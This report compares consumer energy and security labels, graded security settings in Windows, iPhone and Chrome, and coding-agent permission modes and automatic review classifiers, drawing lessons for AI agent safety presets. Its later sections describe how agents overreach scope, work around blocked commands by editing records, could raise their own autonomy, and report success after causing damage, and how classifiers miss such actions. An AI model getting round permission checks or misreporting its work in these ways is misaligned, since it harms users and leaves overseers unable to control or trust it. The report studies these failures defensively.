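A British government study, *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions*, also found that replacing annual kWh with lifetime running cost increased hypothetical choices of the efficient product by 5% to 14%, depending on the type of appliance. *How effective is the European Union energy label?* (2019) reports that showing lifetime costs considerably raised what people would pay for efficiency in an experiment where their choices had real consequences.

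The sales data show a similar mismatch between grades and savings. Doganoglu and colleagues estimate that Belgian buyers would pay €407 more for a C-rated refrigerator than for a G, although the average C saves only €182 of electricity over 15 years. The same buyers would pay €97 more for an E than for an F, and save €140. Buyers may pay extra for a C because they like a good grade, or because C-rated refrigerators are better in ways that the data do not record.

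Energy Star is an even simpler signal, a voluntary mark that a product either has or lacks. Andor and colleagues summarise research by Sébastien Houde, who found that some American shoppers relied mainly on the mark and others on electricity costs, while most did not consider energy information at all.

An overall safety grade for an agent could have the same effect on its buyers. Someone who sees a B may stop reading before learning that the agent can spend money without asking. It would probably help to print the most important consequence next to the grade, such as the largest payment the agent can make without approval, but the refrigerator experiments suggest many people would still rely on the grade.

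### Building to the threshold

Manufacturers know that buyers look at the letter. Under the old label, a refrigerator needed an index below 42 for an A+, below 33 for an A++ and below 22 for an A+++. Cutting the index from 41 to 34 did not change the grade, but a further cut to just under 33 raised it to A++. Andor and colleagues checked 109 models in the online stores of two large German retailers in 2015 and found that their index values clustered just below the three thresholds. Houde found that American manufacturers similarly designed products that barely qualified for Energy Star.

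Kesselring (2025), in *Energy labels in the European Union*, found the same bunching in sales of washing machines and traced it to both manufacturers and buyers. Besides shifting existing machines slightly, the thresholds had the benefit of leading to a new group of products at the threshold for the highest grade. Kesselring found no sign that people paid extra for the greener machines, and argues that competition between manufacturers prevented this.

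An EU country that subsidises products with the energy label must direct the money to the two highest grades that contain a significant number of models, or to higher grades. A manufacturer whose product just misses a grade can therefore lose a subsidy as well as the better letter.

Bunching does no harm if the test measures what buyers care about, since a refrigerator that just earns its grade still uses as little electricity as the grade requires. Bunching is more worrying when a product can do well on the test without being better in use. Suppose an agent needed to resist 95% of a published set of prompt injections to earn an A. A vendor could train its agent on those attacks until it reached 95%, and the agent might still fail against new ones. Keeping some test attacks secret and replacing them regularly would make it harder to train an agent just to pass the test.

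### When most products get an A

To keep the highest grade rare, EU law requires the Commission to set the grades on a new or rescaled label so that it expects no product to earn an A at first and most models to take at least ten years to reach it. Refrigerators, dishwashers and televisions have mostly developed as planned. But according to the European Commission, 90% of the washing machine models in the EU's product database reached A within six years of the label's review. The database does not record sales, so this figure doesn't show how many A-rated machines people bought.

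This kind of grade inflation can accompany real progress. If the manufacturers' figures are right, washing machines have become more efficient faster than the Commission expected. But when nine models in ten share a grade, it cannot help buyers choose among them. The label also gives manufacturers no further reason to improve those models, because there is no higher grade. Adding an A+ would bring back the problem that the 2021 reform removed.

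Moving the thresholds again takes years. The labels the EU revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication, and work since then has tended to be slower. By mid-2026 the EU had revised six of its 15 product labels and introduced two new ones. Thresholds can also turn out to be too strict. A quarter of the electronic display models in the database were rated G, partly because buyers and manufacturers prefer large, sharp screens.

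Agents and the attacks on them change within months, so an agent's grade could become outdated much sooner than a washing machine's. The grade would at least need to include the test date and the version tested. An expiry date would be safer, because the vendor would have to retest the agent against current attacks to keep its grade.

### Who checks the grade

Most manufacturers test their own appliances and declare the result. Among products with an EU energy label, only boilers need certification by an independent body. National authorities check some of the products on sale, but they inspect documents far more often than appliances because a laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model. Even at €1,000 each, testing the roughly two million models in the EU database would cost about €2 billion.

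When authorities do check, they often find problems. In a joint project, authorities from 24 countries examined six groups of products, including air conditioners, tumble driers and water heaters. They found faults in the label display or paperwork for 82% of products in shops and 97% of those online, though some were minor. Of the 265 products sent to a laboratory, 43% had problems with energy performance beyond the permitted tolerance.

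Authorities have little money for testing, so they pick products that they already suspect, and the 43% failure rate does not mean that 43% of all appliances have a wrong grade. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models on the market are faulty, and inspectors test 100 suspicious ones and find 43 faulty. The failure rate is 43% in the laboratory but 10% in the market. The European Commission therefore warns against applying the project's results to other products or to the whole EU. Targeted checks are a good way to catch offenders, but only a random sample can show how far buyers can trust the label in general.

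An agent label that relied on vendors' declarations would need both targeted and random checks. Complaints and reported incidents could guide the targeted checks, and a few random tests each year would give an estimate of how many grades were wrong.

### Labels fitted to the buyer

Even an accurate label can mislead someone whose situation is unusual. The EnergyGuide label on American appliances shows an annual running cost estimated from national averages. Those averages are a poor guide for air conditioners because climate and electricity prices vary widely. Davis and Metcalf (2014), in *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, calculated that the same medium-sized room air conditioner would cost an average of $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida.

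In an online experiment, 2,440 Americans each made three hypothetical choices between room air conditioners. Half saw the standard label, and the others saw a nearly identical one that gave the running cost for their own state.

People who saw the standard label chose about equally efficient air conditioners wherever they lived. With the state label, participants chose more efficient models in states with high running costs and less efficient ones in states with low running costs. The average purchase price barely changed, so people weren't spending much more on efficiency overall, but they spent more of it where efficiency saved more money. The total cost of buying and running the appliance over its life fell by about $10 on average, by about $7 in the third of states with the lowest running costs and by about $23 in the third with the highest.

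Right after making their choices, only 17% of those who had seen the state label knew that it used their state's electricity price. Only 20% of all participants knew how their state's electricity prices compared with the national average, so few could have adjusted the national figure themselves. The standard label carries the warning "Your cost will depend on your utility rates and use", but Davis and Metcalf found no sign that people took this into account, and participants seem to have trusted the one large number on the label.

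The choices were hypothetical, and the experiment left out features such as brand and colour that distract shoppers from the label. Davis and Metcalf therefore also looked at real sales of central air conditioners. Energy Star models had their highest market shares in the Northeast and upper Midwest, not in the South, where running costs are highest. Income may explain part of this, because people who buy air conditioning in cool states tend to be richer.

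Software could tailor its labels much more easily than a manufacturer could tailor a printed one. The description of an agent's "autonomous" preset could draw on the user's connected accounts. It could state that the agent can spend up to $500 from a particular card without asking, instead of warning generally that the agent may make purchases. As with the state labels, people would not need to understand how the software calculated the figure, but it would have to be correct, because few would check it.

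### Security labels for connected devices

Some governments have applied similar labels to the security of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels. Level 1 covers basic requirements such as unique default passwords and software updates, and Level 2 adds requirements for how the manufacturer develops and maintains the device. Manufacturers declare their own compliance with these two levels. For Level 3, an approved laboratory also analyses the software, and for Level 4, its testers try to break into the device. The level therefore depends partly on how closely a device has been checked, and a secure device may have a low level because its maker did not pay for tests.

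The US Cyber Trust Mark has no levels, so a device either qualifies or does not. The Federal Communications Commission adopted its rules in March 2024 and planned a code on the label that buyers could scan for details. UL Solutions, which was to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025 while the programme was still being set up.

Choice experiments suggest that buyers would welcome such labels. Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, found that people were more likely to choose a device with a security label than one without. For two of the labels, people would pay as much for security as for better functions. These choices were hypothetical, and shoppers favoured top-rated refrigerators more clearly in hypothetical choices than in online stores. Security is also harder to check after purchase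 than energy use, which an owner can measure with a cheap meter. A stranger could watch through an insecure camera without the owner ever finding out.

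## Earlier graded security settings in Windows, browsers and phones

Windows, Chrome, the iPhone and Tor Browser all have graded security settings. Like consumer risk labels, these settings use a short scale, but they control what the product does, and the user can change the level at any time. Choosing a level makes many decisions at once, so these settings are the closest precedents for an agent's safety presets.

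### Windows: from constant prompts to a slider

Before Windows Vista went on sale in 2007, most people used their computers through an administrator account, so any program they ran could change the whole system. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which ran programs with ordinary rights even in an administrator's account and showed a prompt when one needed more, for example to install software or turn off the firewall. The prompt appeared on a separate "secure desktop" to stop other programs from forging it.

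Ben Fathi's *User Account Control* gives figures from Microsoft customers who had agreed to share usage data. In Vista's first months, half of all sessions (from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours) included at least one prompt. After Service Pack 1, the first major update, the share was 33%. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. Many developers had rewritten software that required administrator rights unnecessarily, but people also install fewer programs once a computer is no longer new. Windows' own components caused about 40% of the prompts, so Microsoft could have removed many of them itself.

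Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after Service Pack 1. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, but the rise is slightly stronger evidence. If the prompts that disappeared were mostly harmless, users who judged each remaining prompt would probably have refused a larger share. Fathi worried that people were approving out of habit. In a laboratory study at Microsoft, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one.

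Microsoft then tested new designs that showed where a file came from and whether Windows had verified its publisher. With these designs, 83% of participants could explain the prompt. Fathi doesn't give the number of participants, and people who can explain a prompt may still approve a harmful one.

Vista users who disliked the prompts could only turn UAC off, using a setting that was hard to find. Windows 7, released in 2009, offered a slider with four levels, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes:

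| Level | A program tries to change the system | The user changes a Windows setting | Secure desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Prompt | Prompt | Yes |
| Notify about programs only (default) | Prompt | No prompt | Yes |
| Notify about programs only, without secure desktop | Prompt | No prompt | No |
| Never notify | No prompt | No prompt | No |

The default addressed a common complaint from Vista users, one of whom had objected to being asked to confirm "what I just told the computer to do". The third level was for computers that were slow to switch to the secure desktop. It skipped the switch, which removed the protection against forged prompts. To choose between this level and the default, a user had to know what the secure desktop was for.

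Microsoft had compared the top two levels before settling on a default. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a test on an early version of Windows 7 in which half the participants had "Always notify" and half had the new level. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. About 15% of sessions with "Always notify" had more than two prompts, compared with 4% with the new level. An agent could exceed two prompts quickly, since people who approved every action by hand in Yan's simulated day answered 18. But people may tolerate more prompts from an assistant that is doing their errands.

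The two groups had similar rates of malware. DeVaan presents this as support for the less intrusive default, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Both levels showed a prompt before a program was installed, so there was little reason to expect more malware to reach one group's computers. The levels differed in what malware could do once it was on a computer, which the test did not measure. The test also counted only malware that Microsoft's security software had found and removed.

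Beta testers of Windows 7 had already pointed out a more serious problem. The slider was itself a Windows setting, and the default level let users change Windows settings without a prompt. A program could therefore imitate the user's keystrokes and move the slider to "Never notify". DeVaan argued in the same post that this was not a vulnerability, because the malicious program would already have to be running on the computer. Many commenters on the post disagreed and asked for a prompt whenever the level changed. Microsoft soon added one. An agent that can edit files or operate a settings page could raise its own autonomy in the same way, unless changing the preset requires the user's approval at every level.

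The choice of account mattered more than the slider. DeVaan says the most effective way to secure a computer against malware is to run with a standard account, which lacks administrator rights. But the first account on a new computer was an administrator account, and Fathi reports that on 75% of machines it was the only one. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov studied 45 users of Vista and Windows 7 in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010). All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator one. The researchers concluded that 69% did not use UAC correctly. Participants knew standard accounts mainly for their restrictions.

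### Strict levels for people at high risk

Apple's Lockdown Mode is a single switch for the few people whom makers of sophisticated spyware might target personally. It turns off features that an attacker could exploit. According to Apple's *Lockdown Mode support*, the Messages app blocks most types of attachment and disables links. FaceTime blocks calls from anyone the user has not called in the past 30 days. The phone stops using 2G networks and does not join insecure Wi-Fi networks automatically. The browser blocks certain complex web technologies, so some websites load slowly or don't work properly. Ordinary phone calls, plain text messages and emergency features still work.

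Lockdown Mode users can exempt a trusted app or website from the browsing restrictions and keep the rest of the protection. They can't do the same for configuration profiles, which are files that employers often use to change a device's settings. To install one, a user has to turn Lockdown Mode off and then on again, and anyone who forgets to turn it back on loses all the protection.

In 2026 an Apple spokesperson said the company knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device with Lockdown Mode turned on, according to heise's *Apple: iPhone Lockdown Mode "never" hacked*. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Apple has not published how many people use the mode. Suppose spyware makers had broken into 200 iPhones that Apple knew about, and 1% of the people they targeted used Lockdown Mode. Even if the mode gave no protection, only about two of the 200 phones would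 have had it on. Apple also cannot count attacks that nobody has detected.

Since 2021 Apple has alerted users it believes spyware has targeted, and Citizen Lab's *'Unprecedented' Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* repeats the advice that they switch on Lockdown Mode. People at risk therefore do not have to find the setting themselves, and the alert reaches them when they have a specific reason to accept the setting's inconvenience.

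Tor Browser, which hides its users' location by passing their traffic through a chain of relays, has three security levels. "Standard" leaves all website features on. "Safer" turns off JavaScript, the language that runs most interactive pages, on sites without HTTPS, and requires a click before audio or video plays. "Safest" turns off JavaScript everywhere, so many sites stop working. The Tor Project does not publish how many people use each level.

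### A stronger level for a mass audience

Chrome's Safe Browsing, which warns about dangerous sites and downloads, also has three levels: no protection, standard protection (the default) and enhanced protection. The enhanced level checks more, including sites that Google has not yet identified as dangerous, but sends Google more data about what the user does online. It breaks very little, so its main drawback is reduced privacy.

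Thompson and colleagues report that more than a billion people had opted in to enhanced protection by October 2025. Many people will evidently choose a strict setting that isn't the default, at least when it hardly changes how the product works. The count does not show how many people Google had to ask, whether they understood what data they would share, or how many attacks the extra checks stopped.

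Google also chose users with enhanced protection turned on as the first large group to get Chrome's HTTP warning by default. Many had picked that level before Google announced the plan, so they had in effect agreed to whatever Google later added to it. An extra warning does little harm. But if a vendor added bank transfers to an agent's existing "autonomous" preset, people who had chosen it to manage their calendars would have given their agents a power they had never considered.

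### How strongly defaults hold

Organ donation is the standard example of a powerful default. In countries where people are donors unless they opt out, typically more than 90% are registered, far more than where they have to opt in. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) examined whether defaults are usually this strong by combining 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out choices.

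On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, this came to about 27 percentage points, enough to raise uptake from 40% to 67%. The researchers found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average.

The results varied enormously, however. Of the 58, 46 showed a significant positive effect, 10 showed no significant effect, and in 2 the default made people less likely to choose the option. Only about 2% of the variation was due to chance in who took part. The confidence interval does not convey this spread, because it describes only the uncertainty about the average. If the results count about equally, their standard deviation can be estimated from the width of the interval:

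(0.83 − 0.53) / (2 × 1.96) × √58 ≈ 0.58.

About two thirds of defaults would then have effects between 0.1 and 1.3 standard deviations, or from almost nothing to nearly twice the average. A vendor therefore cannot assume that most users will keep a cautious default.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested three explanations for why people keep a default. People may take it as a recommendation, see it as the status quo and be reluctant to give it up, or want to avoid the effort of changing it. Two trained coders rated how far the design of each study they reviewed was likely to involve each of these. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. Effort made no significant difference, but few of the studies had varied it much. Outside the laboratory, effort can vary a great deal. In Chile, people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when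 they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement.

Defaults also had larger effects on decisions about buying products or services, and smaller effects on decisions about the environment. All these factors together still left most of the variation unexplained. The coders' ratings were only a rough guide to what participants had thought.

Trust matters if people treat a default as advice. Tannenbaum and colleagues, cited in the meta-analysis, found that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that default effects shrink or disappear when people take longer to decide. Someone who clicks quickly through an agent's setup screen may therefore be more likely to keep the vendor's choice than someone who stops to compare the presets.

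A security default also has to be tolerable in daily use. A person enrolled in a pension plan may not think about it for years, but Vista's prompts repeatedly drew attention to a setting people disliked, and some experienced users looked for a way to turn it off. People could likewise abandon a cautious preset that interrupts them all day. If the only alternative is full autonomy, they may end up with less protection than a moderate default would have given them.

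### Profiles instead of levels

A scale from cautious to permissive has no good setting for people who are more cautious about some things than others, such as someone who readily shares their location but guards their contacts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to serve such people with profiles, which are presets based on preferences that often occur together. *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016) notes that a typical user would otherwise have to make well over a hundred decisions to manage the permissions on their phone.

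The researchers collected the permission settings of Android users who had received daily reminders to review them, so that the settings would reflect preferences more than neglect. They then grouped people who had allowed and denied similar permissions to similar kinds of app, which produced seven profiles. If most people in a profile denied games access to their location, for example, the profile included a recommendation to deny it. It included no recommendation where people in the profile disagreed or the data were too sparse.

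Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested an app based on these profiles with 72 people on their own phones in *Follow My Recommendations* (2016). The version that made recommendations went to 49 of them. It asked each person three to five questions, chosen according to the apps on their phone and their earlier answers. It then assigned them a profile and listed permissions that they currently allowed but might want to deny. Participants could accept the recommendations one at a time or all together.

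Carnegie Mellon University's *Personalized Privacy Assistants for Big Data & the Internet of Things* (2021) reports that the app had no recommendations for 22 of the 49 participants, because their settings already matched their profiles. The other 27 received 249 recommendations and accepted 196 of them (78.7%), about seven per person.

People might have accepted these recommendations for the same reasons they keep defaults. To check whether the new settings suited participants, the researchers spent six more days sending daily reminders that encouraged them to review their permissions. Participants made other changes in response but reversed only 10 of the 196 recommendations they had accepted (5.1%). This is better evidence that the settings suited them than the acceptance rate is, because the reminders gave them repeated opportunities to change their minds. Six days may still be too short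 for someone to notice that a feature they rarely use has stopped working.

The app also worked only on rooted phones, whose owners have removed the manufacturer's restrictions, so the participants probably knew more about technology than most people. Liu and colleagues did not test whether participants would have accepted equally confident recommendations from the wrong profile, so part of the 78.7% may reflect trust in the app rather than the accuracy of its profiles.

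An assistant could ask similar questions to recommend a preset, such as whether it may spend small amounts or reply to strangers. But the phone app only recommended taking permissions away. If a recommendation was wrong, a feature stopped working and the user could restore the permission. If a profile wrongly recommended letting an agent send money, the user could lose the money before noticing the mistake.

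## Coding agents: from approving each command to automatic review

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex long relied on permission prompts for safety. Both now also offer automatic review, in which a model instead of the user decides whether each action may go ahead. There are enough figures to compare the two approaches, but most come from Anthropic, which wants its customers to use automatic review.

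### From asking about everything to asking about nothing

Claude Code has six settings, called permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what each of them allows:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading, and commands that pass automatic review | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Manual | Reading | Prompt |
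| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands | Prompt |
| Auto | Everything that passes automatic review | Block |
| Don't ask | Reading, and actions the user approved in advance | Denial without a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Prompt or denial in a few cases |

The modes do not form a single scale. "Don't ask" and "Bypass permissions" both remove nearly all prompts, but "Don't ask" blocks anything the user has not already approved, while "Bypass permissions" allows almost anything. Someone who only wants fewer interruptions could end up with either.

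The default has moved far along this list. When Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans. By late November, it was the built-in starting mode on every plan in the terminal and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether to switch.

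Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approval policy. The sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex asks the user. *Codex CLI Approval Framework* (2026), an independent guide, lists three sandboxes (read-only, write access to the project, and full access to the machine) and three approval policies. Codex can ask about almost everything except safe reads, ask only when the agent tries to go beyond the sandbox, or never ask. Users can combine any sandbox with any policy, for nine combinations. The default sandbox lets the agent change the project but keeps the network off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

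Few people would want to compare nine combinations, and OpenAI presented the choice more simply. Until April 2026, users chose between a default mode with frequent prompts and Full Access, which removed them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) introduced a third option that sends requests to a second agent instead of the user.

### How automatic review decides

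Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches", meaning some unused lines of work on their own computer, and Claude proposes a command that would delete branches from the server the whole team uses. In auto mode, Claude Code handles the command in this order:

1. **The user's rules.** A "deny" rule blocks a matching command, an "ask" rule forces a prompt, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run.
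2. **Routine actions.** If no rule matches, Claude Code allows reading and most file edits inside the project without further review. Protected files, such as its own settings, are an exception.
3. **The classifier.** Nearly everything else, including this deletion, goes to a separate model that Anthropic calls the classifier, which allows or blocks it.
4. **After a block.** Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

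Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only commands that it flags go to the second stage, which reasons about them before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages it has read. An agent therefore cannot use its explanations to get a command approved, the way an app developer can try to use the purpose string in an iPhone permission prompt. The drawback is that the classifier may lack the information to identify what a command refers to. If Claude tries to cancel job 123 on a shared computer, the evidence that the job belongs to a colleague may be in output that the classifier never receives.

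Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes the classifier's hard rules, which the user's words cannot override, from its soft rules, which a specific request can override. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's shared history, but an explicit instruction to overwrite the history of a particular branch does. By default, the hard rules block sending code or secrets to outsiders.

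Even a hard rule in the classifier applies only while the classifier is running. A user who wants to send the data anyway can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. "Deny" rules come closer to hard limits because they apply in every mode, and an organisation can set them for all its developers.

Claude Code also has special protection against commands that would delete a user's home directory or an entire disk. In a terminal, both auto and bypass mode ask the user before running these commands and deny them if nobody answers within two minutes. A recent version lets people using bypass mode turn off this prompt with a setting called CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

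Claude Code's classifier blocks Claude from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own interface, which guards against the keystroke trick that worked on early test versions of Windows 7. A settings file inside a project also cannot switch a session to auto or bypass mode.

Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by typing "don't push" to stop Claude from uploading changes. The classifier enforces these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so an instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses the earlier part of a long session.

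Codex's version, Auto-review, covers fewer actions. OpenAI says commands inside the sandbox run without review, and the second agent reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. After a refusal, the first agent must find a safer method or ask the user. Changing the reviewer does not change the sandbox. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers to adjust the sandbox first, much as Google removed the causes of most HTTP warnings before turning the warnings on for everyone.

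### What developers do with prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic gave when it first described auto mode. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Anthropic interprets this contrast as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people approve prompts without examining them because they have seen so many.

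The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan contains many decisions and one bad step is enough to send it back. Suppose a developer objects to 3% of all steps, independently of one another, and a plan has 16 steps. The share of plans with at least one objectionable step is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

A single developer who read everything with equal care could produce both of Anthropic's figures. Developers also normally ask Claude for changes by rejecting its plan, so some rejections are closer to edits.

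Users' settings are more telling, because many users have turned off prompts for some or all commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those who had written a rule. At some point, 62% of users had turned on bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

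Many developers have therefore built a lax preset of their own, often one rule at a time. Someone who adds a rule allowing Python just to stop one repeated prompt may not realise how much else the rule permits. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, because otherwise the most powerful commands would run without being checked by the classifier.

Without automatic review, these users would not realistically review each action carefully by hand. Anthropic made this point when it first described auto mode, calling it a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing permissions but arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checked every action.

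For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

More than three quarters of the practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Most would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, perhaps because developers can often restore what an agent deletes.

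About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they supervised an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. One interviewee stopped worrying about permissions after seeing many similar requests. Others blamed deadlines or felt that constant clicking defeated the purpose of using an agent. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

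A refusal can be ambiguous too, because a "Deny" button does not distinguish between forbidding one command and forbidding the whole approach. After one interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Automatic review raises this problem more often, because Claude normally tries another route after each block.

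### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic compared people with automatic review most directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

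The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. A system that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the habituation found in experiments with browser warnings. Some of it could have occurred because testers who clicked quickly and carelessly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue cannot explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on.

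The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that a paid study was safe. The laboratory setting may have had the same effect in the studies of browser warnings. But knowing about the evaluation may have made some testers more alert than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment does not show whether people become more careful after catching one or after losing work.

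The test may also have been easier for the classifier than ordinary use. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas overreach often looks like a sensible next step in the task. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%.

Even with these reservations, the gap is too large to dismiss, since the testers' rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match the classifier's. For obviously destructive commands, the experiment gives good reason to prefer automatic review to a long series of prompts. It is much weaker evidence about actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

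### Damage in real use

Anthropic also compared the two approaches in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions.

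These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often it flagged each kind. If it flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto sessions, about 6 in 10,000 manual sessions and 7 in 10,000 auto sessions would contain serious harm, which would reverse the ranking. Auto mode was also still a preview, and the people who turned it on may have differed from other users or given Claude different work.

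Public reports give more detail about what can go wrong, but they are no better at showing how often it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, an agent had caused confirmed harm. The others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

Of the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 42% involved files outside the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent. Agents wiped drives, destroyed personal documents and leaked passwords. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they continued as if nothing had happened, so an agent's own report that all went well offers little reassurance.

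In 80 of the 290 reports (28%), users had let the agent act without prompts. This does not show whether turning off prompts makes damage more likely, because people rarely report sessions without prompts that ended well.

Another 31 reports involved prompts that did not tell the user enough to make a decision. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions, and the prompt does not show them. A reviewing model has the same problem if it receives only the command. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by having the classifier consider what an agent has written into a script before the agent runs it, but that does not help with a harmful script that someone else wrote and the classifier has not seen.

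In 28 reports, the agent lost track of an instruction when the software condensed a long conversation. A limit stated to Claude Code's classifier can disappear the same way. In another 38 reports, the instruction was still available but the agent ignored it.

Zhong and colleagues propose making agents' mistakes reversible instead of asking the user about every command. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them, and asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted the user less. YoloFS can undo changes to files on one computer, but it cannot undo the leak of a password.

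### Error rates and vague requests

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. Because the second sample is so small, the true rate of missed overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The classifier's quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreach. Adding the second stage nearly eliminated the false blocks but raised the share of missed overreach to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite shared history.

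A false block is usually less disruptive than an unnecessary prompt, because Claude can try something else without interrupting anyone. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 500 calls would run into about two false blocks. Anthropic also had outside firms attack the system and used some of their findings to strengthen it.

Independent tests have found much higher error rates on requests that leave the scope of a task unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. Each task has a clear goal, but the request may not specify exactly which jobs or files it covers. In April 2026, an early version of auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the correct scope.

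Many actions never reached the classifier, which was part of the problem. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the expected command for deleting old files was unavailable, agents often edited the project's records directly and achieved the same result. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

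Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products, including the open-source agent Qwen Code:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
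| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

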